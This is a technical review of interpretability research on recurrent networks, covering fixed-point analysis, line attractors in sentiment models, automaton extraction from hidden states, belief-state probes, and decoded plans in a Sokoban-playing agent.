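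A state that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.149, 0.220 and 0.318 and reaches 0.853 after ten steps. A state that starts at −0.1 takes the same values with the opposite sign. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value, indefinitely. This is consistent with a memory time of 1.1 steps, which measures how fast information about the state's exact distance from the attractor is lost. The bit depends only on which attractor the state is near.

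An input added inside the tanh for one step can write a new bit. From +0.858, an input of −1 moves the state to 0.279, and it then returns to +0.858. An input of −2 moves it to −0.613, and it continues to −0.858. An input of about −1.287 puts the state on the unstable point at 0, which stores no bit but separates the pulses that flip the bit from those that don't.

### Eight memories in a thousand units

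Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units, with three inputs and three outputs, to store three bits. Each input was mostly zero but occasionally sent a short pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs. They minimised $q$ from each of 600 states, taken from trajectories that covered every transition between memories, and found 26 distinct fixed points.

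Eight of these were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Such a saddle draws in states from a large region and sends them out one of two ways, so it can serve the same function as the zero point in the one-unit network. Sussillo and Barak tested this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse size increased, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory.

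Training produced this structure without anyone specifying it, and the structure was partly redundant, since some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Even so, 26 points and the paths between them briefly describe a network with 1,000 units, and they can be used to predict how it will respond to a pulse of half the usual strength. A set of separate memories with fixed rules for moving between them also resembles a finite-state machine, which other researchers have tried to extract directly from hidden states.

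### A line that accumulates evidence

Separate attractors work well for storing bits, but some tasks require the network to remember a quantity that can take any value in a range. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied one such task, judging whether a review is favourable, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and update gate networks, a simpler gated design, on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

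For the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state over 1,000 test reviews. In an untrained LSTM, the variation was spread over many more directions. The search for fixed points found about 500 per architecture, counting any state with a $q$ below $10^{-8}$, and they lay along a curve, called a line attractor. A state pushed off the curve quickly returns to it, but the state can rest anywhere along it, so its position along the curve can store a running score. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

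The Jacobians explain how the score survives. Let $J^{\text{inp}}$ be the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the input. In the linear approximation, a word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's push goes into mode $a$. The right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ steps. At the LSTM's fixed points, the slowest mode had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so about 84% of the first word's push into the slowest mode remains at the end of the review, compared with about 17% for the next two. The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve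 of fixed points, which was aligned with the weights of the output layer.

The other architectures and datasets gave nearly the same results. One exception was a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracies are consistent with this conclusion. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word regardless of order, scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model was more accurate than all four networks.

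The linear approximation is good for a single step, with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulate, and the linearised LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so most of the task needs only linear addition. The linearised network therefore explains the LSTM's main mechanism but cannot replace it.

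### How "not" changes the next word

The gated networks beat the bag-of-words model on Yelp by about two points, which counting can't explain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced the difference to words that change the meaning of their neighbours. When they shuffled the words of each test review, their best GRU lost about four points of accuracy and fell to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

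They first trained a GRU on an artificial language with known rules. Its words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The network again formed a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. "Extremely" and "not" pushed the state off the line, each in its own direction. The input Jacobian is different off the line, so the same word has a different effect. "Good" added 1 on the line, 2 after "extremely" and −1 after "not". The displacement lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", as the rules required. Removing a single fast-decaying mode from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing one pair of rotating modes did the same for "not".

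To find which words changed how the GRU trained on Yelp responded to later input, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "two", probably because of phrases such as "zero stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in how these words displaced the hidden state, with average memory times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. When the researchers removed the state's component in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling context but still added up positive and negative words, as the interpretation predicted.

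The same plane explained why training had placed the network's starting state far from the line. The starting state's displacement in the plane resembled that of "extremely", so the network gave extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing this displacement reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17 points, while removing a random plane caused no drop. The effect is small, but the control makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

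Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. They gave 400 modifier words a fading influence on the words after them and added extra weight at the beginning and end of each review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the original bag-of-words model. This doesn't prove that the modified model and the GRU work identically, since two models can reach the same accuracy and make different mistakes. But the modified model provides the kind of compact description that Lillicrap and Kording doubted was possible for large networks, at least for a network with a fairly simple task.

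### Changing inputs and slow points

A fixed point exists only for a particular input, and a network reading text gets a new one at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could use an input of zero because the average word vector was very close to zero. Other tasks require a different input. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. With that input on, they found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, with two unstable directions. These fixed points did not exist without the input. The network's state circled each point at a distance, yet the eigenvalues at the point accurately predicted the wave's frequency. Sussillo and Barak left continually changing inputs as a possible extension.

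A search for exact fixed points can miss a usable memory. In the one-unit network, adding a constant input of −0.22 inside the tanh removes the fixed points at 0 and 0.858 and leaves only one, near the negative end. But a state that starts at 0.858 still takes 32 steps to fall below zero, because near 0.58 it moves by less than 0.01 per step. The unit therefore still has a usable memory for any task shorter than that. The slow region near 0.58 contains no fixed point, but $q$ has a small local minimum there.

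Sussillo and Barak call such places slow points. They studied a 100-unit network that had to output the average of its last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers, and found that its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet with only two exact fixed points on it. A normal trial took about 30 seconds of simulated time, too short for the drift along the sheet to matter much. When they added random noise to the trained weights, the points on the sheet became less slow, but the sheet stayed in about the same place and the network still performed reasonably well.

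The theory behind the method also does not fully cover line attractors. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a linear approximation near a fixed point is qualitatively right, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor needs such an eigenvalue, because otherwise the value it stores would decay or grow. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note this gap in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, but add that it has not caused major trouble in practice.

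They were more concerned with two practical problems. The standard method doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state, and its errors accumulate over many steps. Their solution is a variant in which a second model learns alongside the network. This model has its own state $a_t$, and a small auxiliary network $E$ picks the point $e_t$ around which to linearise:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*)$$

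Here $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the state, $x^*$ is the constant input, and both Jacobians come from the recurrent network. The model is linear around each chosen point and can switch to another point at every step. Both models are trained to solve the task, and training also penalises the second model when its state departs from the network's or when $e_t$ is not close to a fixed point.

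On a three-bit memory task with a 100-unit GRU, the switching model followed whole trajectories closely, whereas the standard method had to restart from the true state at every step. But training the GRU and the switching model together also changed the GRU. The jointly trained GRU had eight fixed points, each with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, while a GRU trained alone had a different arrangement. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of the ordinary GRU, it moved to the new arrangement. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, joint training made little difference. The technique is therefore better suited to researchers who can choose how to train their network than to those explaining an existing one.

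### When noise does the work

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which very little can be learned from the fixed points. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the symbols it emits. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as such models. The networks they analysed had 150 units, and their only input was 100 random numbers at each step.

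Without input, every trajectory ended at the same fixed point, although one might expect the network to form a separate attractor for each state of the Markov model. With random input, the hidden state circled in a closed orbit, as the noise pushed it outwards and the recurrent connections pulled it back. The size of the orbit grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. In the simplest case, a two-state Markov model, the orbit had two slow regions, each with its own output probabilities, and the hidden state lingered in one before crossing quickly to the other.

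Torre and colleagues divided the orbit according to how long the state took, on average, to change its most likely output. In the slow regions this took more than eight steps, and runs from the same starting state diverged when the noise differed. During the crossings it took fewer than two steps, and changing the noise had almost no effect. "Kick-zones", where the Jacobian had a few unstable directions, lay between the slow regions and the crossings. The Jacobian was still informative, but the researchers had to compute it along the trajectories instead of only at the fixed point.

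They then traced the crossings to individual units. In the two-state network, two groups of three "kick neurons" were just below their activation threshold in the kick-zones. The units in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group, and each group started crossings in one direction. Two larger populations accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. In a control, changing other neurons left the switching intact. The overshoot and the control are better evidence that the kick neurons specifically trigger the crossings than the failure to switch is.

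The slow regions also did not correspond one-to-one with the Markov model's states. For models whose states form a chain, the networks did not add slow regions as the number of states rose from two to five. They represented the finer differences in output probability by changing how the output layer read the orbit. Where any state could follow any other, the network combined several orbits of the same kind. Counting fixed points or slow regions would therefore give the wrong number of hidden states for a longer chain.

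### Whether networks trained on one task share a solution

An interpretation of one network is more valuable if it also holds for other networks trained on the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that the geometry of the states (their distances and angles) varied between architectures, but the topology of the fixed points (which ones exist and how trajectories connect them) was often the same. For the three-bit task, for example, one network might place its eight memories at the corners of a cube and another at the corners of a stretched and slanted box, with the same connections between them.

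A more recent study found less agreement between networks. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to recognise what a user wants from a short request, such as adding a song to a playlist. On a balanced dataset, the hidden state ended in a different outer region of the state space for each kind of request, and each region aligned with the matching weights of the output layer. But the number and type of fixed points depended on the network's settings and on whether it was an LSTM or a GRU. Requests are short, so the state may not have to stay in one place for long, in which case training would do little to favour one arrangement of fixed points over another.

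Degeneracy is the existence of several different solutions to the same task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured it in 3,400 plain tanh networks. They trained each network on one of four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, or tracking a position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random initial weights to about the same error and compared them in three ways.

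To compare dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a matrix $A$ that predicts the next moment from the present one, and looked for the rotation or reflection $C$ that best matched two networks:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\ \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To compare weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delay and recorded how widely the networks' errors varied.

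Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but more different weights. They made the tasks harder by, for instance, increasing the number of bits to store or lengthening the delay between the two pulses. Networks trained on harder tasks also behaved more alike on the longer trials. The researchers see the similarity in dynamics as support for the Contravariance Principle, the idea that fewer solutions can meet stricter demands. They suggest that the weights diverge partly because a harder task forces each network to move further from its random starting point. Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour. These measures are average distances, so they can fall even if the networks still divide into a few distinct types.

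*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that switch between rhythms. Several internal structures could produce the same behaviour, although in most training runs the network developed a fairly independent population of units for the slow theta rhythm.

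Part of the agreement between networks may come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks still solved standard neuroscience-style tasks, but without attractors or slow regions. They kept the information in directions that changed over time, and some of them did better than the usual solutions on difficult inputs unlike those in training. So these tasks don't require the line attractor or set of separate attractors that ordinary training tends to produce.

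The universality result is therefore easier to reconcile with the work on degeneracy than it first appears, because two networks can share a map of fixed points while differing in their weights, the geometry of their states and the role of each unit. A probe fitted to one network will usually fail on another, because the probe's weights depend on that geometry. The fixed-point map is more likely to carry over, particularly when the task is hard and the training is ordinary. Researchers have to check this by repeating the analysis on independently trained networks, which is easy for networks with 128 units but far too expensive for large language models.

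## Finite-state machines and beliefs recovered from hidden states

The eight attractors of the three-bit network and the paths between them look like a small finite-state machine. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract such machines from hidden states. They usually try to extract a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

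Two states are enough to accept the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

A recurrent network with one unit can do the same job. Let $x$ be +1 for the symbol 0 and −1 for the symbol 1, start at $h = 0.5$, and use the update

$$h \leftarrow \tanh(1.5\,x\,h)$$

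On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through −0.64, −0.74, 0.80 and −0.84. Longer strings give other values, but they all approach −0.858 or +0.858, the two attractors of the one-bit memory described earlier. The positive and negative values form two clusters. If we make the positive cluster the node Even and the negative cluster the node Odd, the network's update reproduces every entry in the table, because a 0 keeps the sign and a 1 flips it.

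*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which extracts automata from networks trained on this parity task, explains why two strings can share a node. If both strings lead to the same hidden state, adding the same symbols to each will again lead to the same state. If the two states are only close together, they stay close as long as the update does not magnify the difference. In the one-unit network, the difference shrinks at each step.

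The clustering hypothesis is that the hidden states of trained networks generally fall into groups, one for each automaton state. It has some theoretical support. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to match the automaton.

### Cutting the state space into boxes

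Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the clusters with a grid. Their networks have $N$ units with values between 0 and 1, and one unit gives the answer.

1. Divide each unit's range into $q$ equal intervals. This cuts the state space into $q^N$ boxes.
2. Make the box that contains the network's starting state the first state of the automaton. A state is accepting if the answer unit is above 0.5.
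3. From there, feed the network each possible symbol. If the new hidden state falls in an unvisited box, add a state and an arrow to it. If it falls in a visited box, add only the arrow.
4. Repeat this from the first hidden state that reached each new box, until every automaton state has an arrow for every symbol.
5. Merge any automaton states that no further input could tell apart.

In their worked example, with two units and $q = 3$, the search reaches six of the nine boxes. After merging, the automaton accepts the strings that never contain three 0s in a row.

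Different values of $q$ can give different automata, several of which may classify the whole training set correctly. Omlin and Giles recommend trying $q = 2, 3, \dots$ in order and keeping the first automaton that classifies the whole set correctly, which was also the smallest in their experiments. They tested this on a random language with a ten-state automaton, using 25 eight-unit networks for each size of training set. The table gives average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

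| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The extracted automaton was more accurate than the network it came from. Omlin and Giles explain that the network's internal version of the automaton becomes unstable on long strings, whereas an automaton's states cannot drift. This stability helps someone who wants to learn the language, but it makes the automaton a less faithful explanation of the network, because the automaton gives right answers on long strings where the network gives wrong ones.

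The method always finishes, because the number of boxes is finite, but it doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network. A single hidden state represents every state in its box, so the automaton will be wrong if a box contains states that later behave differently. Smaller boxes reduce this risk, but more of them are needed, and the number grows very quickly with the number of units. With $q = 2$, eight units give 256 boxes and 50 units give about $10^{15}$.

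### Learning an automaton by asking the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L\* instead of fixing the boxes in advance. L\* is an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a regular language from a teacher, and here the trained network serves as the teacher. The teacher must answer membership queries (does this string belong to the language?) and equivalence queries (is this proposed automaton correct and, if not, on what string does it fail?).

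For the parity network, L\* first tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts the first two and rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state. The network also rejects 10 and accepts 11, so from the second state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the start. Every state now has an arrow for every symbol, and L\* proposes the two-state automaton. If this automaton were wrong, a counterexample would supply a new ending to add to the earlier strings, and the network's answers on these longer strings could separate states that had looked identical.

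Membership queries are easy, because the researchers just run the network. Equivalence queries are hard, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton built from the hidden states:

1. Put all hidden states in one group.
2. Explore the rough automaton and the L\* automaton side by side until they conflict over some string.
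3. Run that string through the network. If the L\* automaton is wrong, return the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, split the group that caused the conflict and start exploring again.

To keep the process from stopping too early, they make the first split much finer than the later ones.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network disagrees with the proposed automaton, so the final automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. But the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly.

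On the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, the method recovered the right automaton from each network in under two seconds. It also recovered 36 of 54 random regular languages exactly. The grid method, with $q = 2$, did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the networks that Weiss and colleagues used for the comparison. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

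The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. One LSTM learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The extraction soon found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. However, the extraction failed to describe this network accurately. Before running out of time, it proposed an automaton with 134 states that was little better than chance on the training set. L\* does not tolerate noise, so each irregularity in a network's behaviour adds states.

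L\* also requires a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks read lists of decimal numbers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract lattice automata, which can handle very large or infinite alphabets.

Even a perfectly extracted automaton would describe only which strings the network accepts. Two networks that accept the same strings have the same minimal automaton, even if they store its states differently. To learn how a network stores those states, researchers have to compare the automaton with the network's hidden states.

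### Reading a coarser automaton from the state

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, compared the hidden states of recurrent networks with the states of finite automata for about 500 random regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. They trained one network per language, ran each string through both the network and the true automaton, and trained a probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. Linear probes did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither was very accurate, and accuracy was lower for larger automata.

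The researchers suspected that the networks treated some automaton states as the same. They therefore merged the pair of states whose merger most improved the probe's accuracy, and repeated this until only two groups remained. Any merger makes the probe's task easier, so they also merged states at random for comparison. Their method reached 90% accuracy after fewer mergers than random merging did. For a simple e-mail language, the first mergers joined states used to read the same kind of letter sequence in different parts of the address. For a date language, the first mergers joined states that corresponded to the same position in the string.

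These mergers can't be the whole explanation if the network classifies every string correctly. For any two states of the smallest automaton, there is some ending that one accepts and the other rejects, so a network that confused them would misclassify some strings. Either the networks made such errors, which is plausible after 1,000 training strings, or they kept the distinction in a form that the probes missed. The evidence for a linear map to a coarser automaton is good, but showing that the networks use it would require an intervention.

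### Where clusters stop working

A context-free language, such as the language of balanced brackets, can contain nesting of any depth. No finite automaton accepts exactly the balanced strings, because it would need a new state for every depth. A fixed number of clusters can therefore match such a language only up to a certain depth.

Weiss and colleagues encountered this limit with an LSTM and a GRU that they trained on balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, until it reached eight. For the GRU, the search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The researchers also clustered the hidden states with k-means, but even with up to 100 clusters, the resulting automata were only roughly right to depth three.

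An automaton needs 11 states to track up to ten open brackets of one kind, not counting a state for rejected strings. With two kinds of bracket it needs 2,047, because it must also remember their order. A counter describes the one-bracket case much better than a list of clusters, because the rule "add one for each opening bracket" covers every depth. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) found signs of such a rule in an LSTM language model trained on natural text with implicit grammatical structure. The updates to the model's memory took roughly two or three distinct values, which helped it count nesting depth, although the stored total could take many values.

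Natural language also contains nested clauses, and a network that predicts text has to track grammatical number, topic and much else at once. There are far too many combinations for an automaton to have a node for each, so a single automaton is unlikely to describe the whole hidden state of a network trained on natural language. Separate variables may still be readable, as grammatical number was. Another option is to extract a richer kind of machine, such as a tree automaton, which reads branching structures instead of flat strings. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) belongs to a line of work on these automata.

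### Tracking probabilities instead of states

An automaton is always in one state, but a network that reads partly random sequences often can't determine which state their source is in. Slimi and colleagues list several probabilistic models that researchers have fitted to clustered hidden states in place of automata, including hidden Markov models, whose unobserved states are here called process states. Torre and colleagues studied networks that only had to generate sequences with the statistics of hidden Markov models. Predicting such sequences is harder, because the network receives only the symbols and has to infer the process state.

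An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which is a list $\eta$ of the probabilities that the process is in each of its states. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits the symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the predictor sees $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

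Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. Its states are A (about to emit the 0), B (about to emit the 1) and C (about to emit the random bit). A predictor that does not know which state the process started in gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. State A could not have emitted it. State B always emits a 1 and moves to C, so C gets a weight of 1/3. State C emits a 1 half the time and moves to A, so A gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A.

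| Symbols seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first, third and fourth rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. A network that stored only its next-symbol prediction would therefore predict later symbols less accurately.

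This process is exceptional in producing only a few possible beliefs, which an automaton with one node per belief could track. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) notes that even a model with finitely many process states generally produces infinitely many beliefs. With three process states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the reachable points often form an intricate pattern. A clustering method would have to divide this pattern arbitrarily, but researchers can train a linear probe to predict the coordinates of each point.

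### Reading beliefs from trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three states, three symbols and a fractal pattern of beliefs. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the probabilities of the three states. The map reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every point to the middle of the triangle of possible beliefs.

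Beliefs and next-symbol predictions cannot be separated in Mess3, because each can be calculated linearly from the other. A second process, in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it, has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share a next-symbol prediction. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. No single layer contained the full pattern, and the map worked only when given all layers together.

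For a recurrent network, part of this result follows from theory. The hidden state is the network's only record of the past, so a network that predicts as well as possible must keep in that state all the information that matters for the future. This information need not be linearly extractable, however. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear belief representation.

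Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found linear belief representations in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs as well as transformers. Besides Mess3, they used two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Both can be described compactly by a similar update to a short vector whose entries need not be probabilities. One description uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit, which explains the word "quantum" in the title, but the networks are ordinary.

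For the LSTM and the transformer, the angles between decoded beliefs matched the true angles with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00 on all three processes. For beliefs approximated from only the last three symbols, the $R^2$ was between 0.36 and 0.88. Untrained networks gave a poor fit. These results are strong evidence that trained recurrent networks make beliefs easy to extract, but Riechers and colleagues did not change the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

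Nobody knows the process states behind natural language, so researchers cannot compute the true beliefs that a probe would need as labels. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, avoided this problem by using known processes. They took six open, ordinary language models without further training and prompted them with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

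They also edited the residual stream at the last ten positions, replacing the part that encoded the current belief with the encoding of another belief. The model's next-letter probabilities moved towards those implied by the new belief, most reliably when they made the change in the last third of the layers. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

The $R^2$ values overstate how much the models track, because for most types of process, activity from much simpler letter sequences also gave high probe scores. The next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines them. Balcells and colleagues changed the rest of the belief and decoded the change in later layers, but did not show whether it affects later predictions.

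Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, is largely recurrent. According to Qwen's model card, 24 of the model's 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries a matrix from token to token. The probes read the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show whether those matrices also hold the beliefs.

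## A plan decoded from a network that plays Sokoban

Unlike a belief state, which concerns the source of a network's inputs, a plan concerns the network's own future actions, so researchers can check a decoded plan against what the network later does. They have done this most thoroughly for a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They decoded its future moves from its hidden state, changed them, and then found in its weights much of the mechanism that produces them.

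### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor squares and walls. The player moves up, down, left or right and must push every box onto a target square. Moving into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can't be moved out. A single bad push can make a level unsolvable, so the game requires planning. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

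The network is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It learns by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for each move. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both solved over 97% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

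The DRC has three LSTM layers whose states are laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 memory cells $c$ and 32 exposed values $h$ for every square. The values with the same index on all squares form a channel. Each layer computes a square's new values from its three-by-three neighbourhood, using the same small kernels of weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore travels one square each time a layer is applied, except through a pooled summary of the whole board.

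The DRC runs all three of its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The state then carries over to the next move, so the network is recurrent over both depth and time.

### What the probes predict

Bush and colleagues suspected that the network stores its plan as a map. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. They got the labels by letting the agent finish the game. The smallest probe used only one layer's 32 memory cells at the square in question and had 160 weights. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

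Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted this label would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 over the five labels for the second layer.

| Prediction | Squares the probe sees | Network's state | Raw board |
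|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's next arrival | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the board contains no information about the walls and targets around it. Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but hardly improves the probe on the network's state, so the network evidently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

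Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a timed list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes given a layer's memory cells for the whole board, with 64 times as many weights, predicted the action a given number of moves ahead only slightly better than the baseline. The plan is therefore more like arrows drawn on the board than a list of instructions. The arrows don't show which box the agent will push first, so they are not a complete plan.

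Taufeeque and colleagues found similar maps on harder levels. Their probe read all three layers at one square and reached an F1 of 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the agent's moves. It predicted at least 90% of box pushes correctly 50 moves in advance.

### How the plan grows

To see whether the plan develops over time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed. In individual levels, the arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once.

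Some plans also changed. In one level, the first decoded plan sent a box through a short corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced this one.

Extra time to compute also improves the results. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave their network six additional steps before its first move, it newly solved 6.9% of the medium-difficulty levels but newly failed 2.2%, a net gain of 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it newly solved, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

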